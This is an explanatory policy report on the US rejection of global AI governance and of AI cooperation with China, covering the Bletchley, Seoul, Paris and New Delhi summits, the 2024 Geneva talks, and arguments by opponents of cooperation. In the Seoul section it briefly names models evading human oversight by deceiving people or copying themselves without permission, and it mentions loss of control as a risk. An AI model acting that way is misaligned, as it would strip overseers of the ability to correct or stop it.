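# US opposition to AI cooperation with China and the split among Western governments over AI governance

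## What had governments agreed on AI before 2025, and what part did China play?

Since February 2025 the United States has rejected global governance of AI, meaning rules, bodies or processes through which many states jointly steer the technology. It has also warned other governments against working on AI with authoritarian states, by which it mainly means China. Vice President JD Vance gave that warning at an AI summit in Paris. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, he offered to work with partners on American terms, but not with regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda". Not all other Western governments have followed, and in 2026 the United States opened AI talks with China while still refusing international rules.

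The United States objects both to cooperating with China and to international governance of any kind. The same officials often hold both objections, but someone might distrust Beijing and still want common rules among allies, or dislike international rules and still be content to bargain with Beijing directly.

By contrast, President Biden's administration, in office until January 2025, signed a declaration on AI safety alongside China in November 2023 and sent officials to meet a Chinese delegation in May 2024. Judging the later refusal depends partly on how much these steps achieved, because it is easy to overstate how much cooperation there was to give up.

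### The risks and the instruments

Most of this diplomacy concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 also included some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities in their definition, which appears in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

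The Bletchley governments worried first about misuse. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help criminals with cyber-attacks and fraud. The governments also worried about accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and noted that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Sunak thought this very unlikely and told the public not to lose sleep over it, but he considered the possible consequences serious enough for governments to act.

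A rival state has its own reasons to fear AI accidents, which could happen there first. Misuse is more awkward for rivals to discuss, because the word covers both what terrorists might do with AI and what governments do with it.

The instruments available to governments ranged from voluntary declarations to binding treaties. Governments endorse a voluntary declaration publicly, but it creates no legal duty, and a signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment. A standing forum, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), meets between summits and can issue principles or reports, which members are usually free to disregard. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, identified a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding treaty in the field, but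 doubted its force because it sets minimum standards, lacks a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance, and may not cover national-security uses.

The United States and China never agreed to a treaty on AI. Everything they both endorsed before 2025 was voluntary, including a United Nations General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that member states adopted by consensus in early 2024.

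### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain's invitation to China to attend the first AI summit became public in September 2023 (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*), while the British government was accusing Chinese intelligence of employing a researcher in Parliament.

Some members of Sunak's party objected. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) describes a letter in which Truss, his predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news. He accepted that China might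 learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but preferred that to excluding it from the start. Sunak defended the invitation by saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

The organisers split the difference. Chinese officials would join the first day, and the second would be for "like-minded" countries.

On that first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They said the companies that build such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also agreed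 to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

The Bletchley Declaration set no limits on AI models and gave nobody the right to inspect them. It contains hardly anything that a government could clearly break, so it can't show whether Truss was right about whether China would keep its word.

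China's delegate, the vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. His delegation called for cooperation on safety and a larger voice for developing countries, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) quoted two American specialists who read the occasion differently. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought it very important that China, one of the two main developers of frontier models, was there. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security took Wu's remark about rights as a complaint about US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened two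 weeks earlier. He said that anyone who concluded from the summit that the two countries were coming together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees".

The second day partly supports Drexel. China was missing from Britain's list of participants and from the group photograph, but China's science ministry later said that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The governments that appeared publicly endorsed a separate statement on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, together with leading Western AI companies. China did not back the statement, and its science ministry declined to say why. Britain's deputy prime minister had already said that it might not be appropriate for China to attend some sessions. It is hard to tell from this how far China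 chose to stay out and how far Britain limited its involvement.

The week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak had announced the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and the United States announced its own at the summit. By May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also promised institutes, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union then agreed that these bodies should cooperate as a network, which did not include China.

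### Seoul, May 2024

Almost as many governments signed a statement at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together, as had signed at Bletchley six months earlier. CSIS counts 29 signatories for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul, but most of that drop comes from counting different kinds of document. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a leaders' declaration from 21 May, with the 11 signatories, and a ministers' statement from the next day, with 27 countries and the European Union. The 11 are exactly the governments that had endorsed the testing statement at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, joined the ministers' statement, while Brazil, Ireland and China dropped out.

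| Text | Governments behind it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Did not back it |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

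China did attend the meeting. CSIS notes that the hosts invited it only to the ministers' session, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it among the governments there in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that Chinese officials, academics and companies came in person and joined the discussions on safety. The British did not explain why China had not signed, and said they looked forward to "continued engagement".

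The ministers' text went further than the Bletchley declaration. Its signatories agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could meaningfully help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to share testing methods between safety institutes. China signed the general statement of concern but stayed out of both wider texts that dealt with testing. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the hosts had given China a different status from other guests, but they suggest that its signature at Bletchley was weak evidence of what it would accept once talks turned to practical measures.

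Sixteen AI developers, including at least one from China, went further than Beijing by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. They promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models, though these commitments were also voluntary.

### The Geneva talks

The United States and China held their first official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Biden and President Xi Jinping had endorsed talks between government experts when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

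The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department as the leaders of the American delegation. Commerce Department officials also attended. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries for science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

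The Americans wanted an open line of communication about AI risk, and they used the meeting to raise misuse of AI, including by China. An American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) beforehand that measures to protect technology were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was willing to start a channel for discussing them. It was also pressing China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024).

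China brought a broader agenda to the talks. According to its foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated, China called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and for a widely accepted global framework of standards. It also sternly protested American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector. The two governments published separate accounts of the talks, and Geopolitechs found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese one.

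The Americans hoped to discuss safety without changing the chip controls, but the Chinese treated the controls as part of the same discussion. Analysts at RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, warned soon afterwards that the two countries could not fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship.

In August 2024, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, still agreed in Beijing to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese account in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). In November, Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes this as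 the most significant advance of the process and the other results as modest. The second round never took place. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, still described the Geneva meeting as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

Timing probably explains much of the failure to hold a second meeting on AI. The August agreement came only about ten weeks before the US presidential election, and the American officials who made it had left office by late January. The dispute over chips cannot have helped. Arms-control talks held in November 2023 also led to no second meeting, and Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, reported American complaints that Beijing had declined to schedule one. That gives some support to the view that China is slow to let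 such talks become routine. But China had agreed to meet again on AI, and the evidence does not show that Beijing let the matter drop.

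## Why did Washington refuse the Paris declaration and sign the one in New Delhi?

The next AI summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks into President Trump's second term. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, though China and other governments did. At the following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Yet it endorsed that summit's declaration, as did China, the European Union and every member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies.

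Washington probably refused the Paris declaration and signed the New Delhi one mainly because of their wording. In Paris, governments committed to starting new United Nations bodies on AI governance, whereas the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "governance".

### Paris, February 2025

France wanted a different kind of summit from Britain's. The British had capped attendance at Bletchley Park at 100 people, while CSIS counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries in Paris. The French called theirs the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote AI adoption and attract investors, who committed more than €109 billion to France. He could hardly have planned this in the three weeks between Trump's inauguration and the summit, so the summits' move away from safety began before Trump took office.

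Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four promises, none of which concerned the Paris declaration: to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and protect American workers.

Vance spent much of the speech arguing against regulation. He said that heavy rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and would help the companies that already dominated it. Those companies were often the ones demanding safety regulation most aggressively, he said, so governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He had a point, because a large company can absorb legal costs that would put a small one out of business. But his argument applies to laws that bind companies, and the Paris declaration placed no duties on any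 company.

Vance took his examples from the European Union. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, made American companies take down posts and police "so-called misinformation". He also complained that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid it. Neither law is mainly about AI. Vance objected to the EU's treatment of American technology companies in general, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them.

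Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke next, after Vance had left. She said AI had to be safe to win people's confidence but also promised to cut red tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

Vance said that America wanted to work with everyone in the room, and that trust would require "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it. He did not reject international rules outright, and his position was milder than the one his colleagues took in New Delhi a year later.

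Late in the speech, he warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the United States would protect its chips and AI from theft and work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He told other governments that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment that he said authoritarian states subsidised and exported cheaply. In his view, countries that accepted such deals were chaining themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure.

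The security case against working with China covers far more than equipment, but Vance, who did not name China, warned mainly about buying technology and becoming dependent on it. Signing a statement of principles alongside China does not create that kind of dependence.

The French presidency issued the Paris declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on the day of Vance's speech. It is short and sets out six priorities. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI; make it inclusive, ethical and safe; encourage innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market; make AI good for jobs; make it sustainable for the planet; and increase coordination in international governance.

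The declaration listed a few projects along with its priorities. Some governments had founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The sentence most likely to trouble Washington was the one in which the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

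The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classes the Paris declaration as a legally non-binding instrument. EU governments had approved it on 6 February, before the summit opened.

Counts of the signatories vary. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CNW (2025), a press-release service, dates that copy to 12 February. CSIS gives 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Late signatures probably explain the difference, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had said more countries might join. Besides the United States and Britain, the Canadian list also lacks other countries, such as Saudi Arabia, which had signed at Bletchley.

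### Britain's reasons and America's

A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had refused to sign because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister answering a question from the House of Lords five months later, repeated both reasons almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

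Britain's official explanation was that it wanted a more substantial text, but anonymous sources gave a different impression. A person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report. Another British source told PYMNTS, a financial news site, that the declaration contained language Britain had been unable to amend. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

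Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a spokesperson as saying "This isn't about the US". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

Britain's official reasons for refusing in Paris became less convincing a year later, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not address global governance or national security. If those gaps had been decisive in Paris, Britain should have refused again. It could answer that a vague promise about governance is worse than none, which would support part of its official account. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, so a wish to stay close to Washington seems at least as good an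 explanation.

The American reasons are harder to establish because, the Law Gazette noted, the United States declined to give them. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks on the text told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that they objected to passages on sustainable and inclusive AI. CSIS reports both explanations. The British defence institute RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, treats the supposed objection to language on diversity and inclusivity as widespread speculation. The news magazine Worldcrunch thought the American worldview mattered more than any particular wording.

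The account from the official who was present for the talks deserves the most weight, though it comes from one anonymous person describing another government's motives. Nobody in these accounts said the Americans refused because China was signing.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India took the French format much further. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports more than 300,000 registered delegates and 500 sessions. Staff from the think tank Brookings attended, and its *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion for AI infrastructure.

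The official theme was now impact, which in practice meant using AI in farming, health care, education and public services. This suited India and many other developing countries. Brookings links the change of theme to their fear that costs, regulations or unsuitable products would shut them out of AI. Many AI safety specialists still came, but DGA Group found that they discussed biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control mostly at side events, while political and business leaders largely avoided these subjects in public.

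AI companies' promises at the summits changed in the same direction. In Seoul, they promised not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set in advance. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as a retreat, but adds that several companies had never published the safety plans they promised in Seoul.

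Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said so many times. He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the two bodies the Paris signatories had committed to starting, for maintaining an atmosphere of fear.

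Kratsios also called climate and equity ideological obsessions that became excuses for bureaucracy, and said that centralising control in the name of safety made tyranny more likely. He feared that the world would leave AI undeveloped, as he believed it had done with nuclear power for decades. By contrast, according to IAPS, OpenAI head Sam Altman suggested at the same summit an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

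Kratsios offered American technology instead of common rules. He presented it as a route to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run and control the AI it depends on. He argued that no country could build everything itself, from chips and data centres to models, so real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. He announced a scheme to include foreign AI companies in American export packages, a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad, and new sources of finance, including a fund at the World Bank.

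A country using American chips and models might come to depend on the United States, which is a problem for this idea of sovereignty. Kratsios replied that American companies would build infrastructure that the buyer would own, and that sensitive data could stay inside the country's borders. That would give the buyer some protection, but owning a data centre does not guarantee a supply of new chips.

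Kratsios told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. Yet the New Delhi declaration, which the US endorsed, was close to purely symbolic. The White House press release about his visit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), covers the export schemes and the rejection of global governance but does not mention the declaration.

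Kratsios's delegation had time to study the text before he spoke. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to EU governments on 10 February, ten days before his speech, matches the final version almost word for word. Earlier drafts seem to have contained more. DGA Group reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons", a collection of free tools and tests, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. "Inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the final text. DGA Group thinks the drafters softened it under outside pressure but does not say who applied the pressure. The United States is an obvious candidate, given Kratsios's views on equity and safety, but this evidence does not show that it was responsible.

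*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsements, from 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the total had reached 91 by 24 February.

### The two texts compared

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
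|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding, with the word "voluntary" ten times |
| Institutions | Commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel; closer coordination of international governance | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, research and examples; no mention of the UN or of governance |
| Safety | Safe AI among the priorities; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits; no mention of frontier AI | Secure and trustworthy AI; voluntary measures by industry; no mention of safety or frontier AI |
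| Inclusion | Inclusive AI, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Affordable access for all countries and benefits for all parts of society; no mention of rights or inclusion |
| Environment | Sustainable AI; an observatory on energy use | Energy efficiency; AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources |

Neither declaration was binding, so legal force cannot explain the American change of mind. The New Delhi declaration does make this clearer. It repeats the word "voluntary" and has governments only "take note" of most of the summit's projects, a diplomatic phrase that commits them to nothing. Brookings suggests that the American signature may reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while Washington rejects binding rules and new governance bodies. That seems right but incomplete. The Paris declaration was voluntary too, so the subject of the cooperation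 must also matter to Washington.

The passages on safety probably mattered less. The Paris declaration said so little about safety that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged governments not to sign it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Vance and Kratsios both disliked the emphasis on safety, and the weaker language in New Delhi must have made it easier for the Americans to sign. Still, those who tried to explain the refusal in Paris did not cite the passages on safety.

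The language on inclusion and the environment is a better explanation. Kratsios openly attacked both causes, and the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" are missing from the New Delhi declaration. Much of the substance remained, however. The signatories still wanted affordable AI for every country and acknowledged that AI uses a great deal of energy and natural resources. Washington could evidently accept these aims in different words. The wording may well have been an obstacle in Paris, and perhaps enough on its own to make Washington refuse.

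The declarations also differed in substance on international institutions. The Paris signatories promised to help start two UN bodies and made coordinating international governance a priority. In New Delhi, governments acknowledged a set of voluntary platforms and promised to respect national sovereignty. This difference is the best single explanation for Washington's change of position, and it fits both the anonymous official's account of the refusal in Paris and Kratsios's attack on the UN dialogue. Its effect can't be fully separated from that of the change in vocabulary, though, because New Delhi's drafters dropped the UN bodies and the disputed words from the same text.

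The host may have made some difference too. Vance was in open dispute with the European Union in Paris, while the Americans in New Delhi were courting India as a large customer. They issued a separate declaration with India that promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Refusing to endorse the host's declaration would have been awkward, and endorsing it required almost nothing of the United States. But India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, where the Americans did not sign, so goodwill towards India cannot have been enough on its own.

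### Whether China's signature mattered

China signed both declarations, so its signature alone cannot explain why the United States refused the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one. The New Delhi signatories should have made Washington more uncomfortable, because they include Russia, Iran and Cuba, none of which is on the Canadian list of Paris signatories.

The United States may have objected to signing alongside China in 2025 and stopped minding by 2026. China was less prominent at the New Delhi summit. In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke on behalf of Xi Jinping and said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI. Chinese organisations also launched an AI safety association there with considerable publicity. In New Delhi, a vice minister, Chen Jiachang, led a smaller delegation that made fewer announcements, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese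 New Year holiday, as IAPS suggests. The United States may have found it easier to sign a declaration that Beijing was not using to promote itself.

There is little evidence for this, however. The reported American objections in Paris were to the declaration's content, and Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes did not extend to joint statements. The Los Angeles Times also described China's signature as a surprise, which makes it less likely that Washington refused because of it.

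China may have influenced the US refusal indirectly. It had argued in Geneva in 2024 that the United Nations should lead on AI governance, and the Paris declaration supported UN bodies, so American officials could have seen the declaration as favourable to Beijing. But they would have had the same reason to dislike it even if China had not signed.

Rivalry with China was still part of the American message in New Delhi. Kratsios did not name the country, but he suggested that competitors' apparent breakthroughs drew partly on American innovation, and he promised buyers secure supply chains with little risk of hidden "backdoors". Like Vance in Paris, he was trying to influence whose technology other countries would buy.

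## Who argues against cooperating with China on AI, and on what grounds?

Vance and Kratsios mostly warned other governments about buying Chinese technology. Others in Washington have argued in more detail against cooperating with Beijing on AI, among them Republican committee chairmen in Congress, think-tank analysts and a former official from Biden's White House. Few of them want the United States to stop talking to China, but most oppose offering concessions to reach an agreement, especially looser export controls on advanced chips.

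Opponents of cooperation start from the premise that China uses AI for military power, surveillance and influence. There is good evidence for this, though it is stronger on the Chinese armed forces' aims than on their current capabilities. The premise is also a stronger argument against selling China chips than against talking to it about accidents or terrorism.

### The argument in five premises

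1. China uses AI for military power, surveillance and influence. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that AI could decide which side in a war sees, decides and strikes first, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, gave evidence the same day. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) lists military uses from drones and cyber warfare to nuclear and biological weapons.

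2. Cooperation would pass China useful knowledge. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), two FDD fellows, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, recall a 2006 agreement that put a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme. They say that entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs over the next decade, and that China had its own state-owned competitor by 2020.

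3. China would not keep an agreement, and nobody could check whether it did. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made this point in a letter to five senior officials, reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He accused the Chinese Communist Party of a long history of deception, and said an AI deal would be harder to monitor than nuclear arms control.

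4. Limits would cost the leader more than the follower. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank, warns that if the United States restrained its AI companies, other countries could use the chance to catch up or overtake. Mast thinks the stakes are higher still because AI helps to improve AI, so a lead tends to grow.

5. Beijing would trade talk of safety for looser export controls. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, says the Geneva talks of 2024 showed this. According to McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls.

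China's military use of AI is the reason it would matter if Beijing gained from cooperation. The other four premises explain how Beijing would gain, or why the United States would get little in return. The argument does not need all five. For example, the risk of leaks would justify caution even if China kept every promise.

McGuire oversimplifies slightly, because the people China sent to Geneva were not all diplomats. But China did protest American restrictions there, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supports talks, describes the same mismatch between the two sides.

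Carnegie also thinks Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take the same position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the two countries to exchange technical practices but not negotiate over export controls. Many opponents and supporters of cooperation therefore agree that the US should not trade chips for promises, but they disagree about whether anything useful is left to discuss once chips are excluded.

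### Three different conclusions

De la Bruyère and Picarsic come closest to rejecting cooperation altogether. Two months before the Geneva talks, they called hoping for Chinese cooperation on AI "a fool's errand". They cited Beijing's conduct on the COVID-19 pandemic, climate change and sanctions against North Korea as evidence that it uses joint efforts for its own advantage. But they also wrote that a country should earn cooperation, which implies that China could.

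Some Democrats share their distrust, and party is a poor guide to who opposes talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In the same article, the Republican senator James Lankford supported the administration's plan for talks. Later that year, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

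Opponents of cooperation more commonly favour talks without concessions. McGuire is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no position of its own. He wants Washington to limit dialogue to safety while running a campaign of "maximum pressure" that would close the loopholes China uses to buy, rent or smuggle American computing power. He expects Beijing to bargain seriously only once it is far enough behind to fear American AI. But he accepts that both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and that this will eventually require cooperation.

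Banks's letter calls it "wholly appropriate" to put AI on the agenda with China, though he is often quoted as a hardliner. He dismisses a "grand bargain" and proposes a test instead. If the United States would adopt a policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, it should ask China to do the same. Requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents might pass this test, since Banks suggests considering that at home anyway. A cap on the power of new models would almost certainly fail it, because he thinks America must be first to build AI that can improve itself.

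R Street also welcomes talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, and objects only to binding commitments. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, took a similar view of talks on nuclear risk before Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026. In the committee's *ICYMI* (2026), he calls such talks important but does not expect them to produce agreements.

Mast's position is less clear. Asked in May 2026 how Washington should approach AI talks with China, he talked about chip sales. He said America doesn't sell China F-35 fighters because it wants to stay ahead, and that he saw AI "in the exact same way". The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China* (2026) does not report him opposing the talks themselves. But in a discussion the next month, included in the Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026), he said he wanted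 superiority over China and that settling for parity would mean losing, which makes it difficult to see what mutual limits he could accept.

The administration uses some of the same premises to defend its own talks with China. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A month later, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

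The administration has nonetheless allowed China to buy some of what Mast and FDD want to withhold. In December 2025, Trump allowed the US chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share, as MeriTalk reported. More powerful chips remained banned. Much of the recent argument against helping China is aimed at this decision, which Trump made before his government had any AI dialogue with Beijing.

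| | Talks with Beijing | Agreement on AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Bruyère and Picarsic | Against | Against | Against relaxing them |
| McGuire | For, on safety alone | Not until the US lead is much wider | Close all loopholes |
| Banks | For, on a few subjects | Only steps the US would take anyway | Tighten and put into law |
| R Street Institute | For | Voluntary norms only | No position in its article |
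| Bessent | For | A protocol on best practices | Government bans the best chips but allows H200s |

Rejecting international bodies regardless of what China does is a separate position, which none of the five premises supports. Kratsios's objections to global governance would still apply if China became perfectly trustworthy or left the United Nations. De la Bruyère and Picarsic, by contrast, want democratic countries with market economies to set global norms for AI. Mast also wants some international coordination. He defends the Match Act, a bill that would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chip-making equipment more closely with America's.

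### What the Chinese military wants from AI

Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from procurement requests by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. They used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read many of the ones on command, intelligence and targeting themselves.

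The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, and for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. Others were for tools to predict unrest and political tension around the world from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values such decision aids partly because it considers its officers weak.

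A request for bids shows what an army wants, but the army may never receive a working system. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the researchers think they were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. The documents have since gone offline and the report does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

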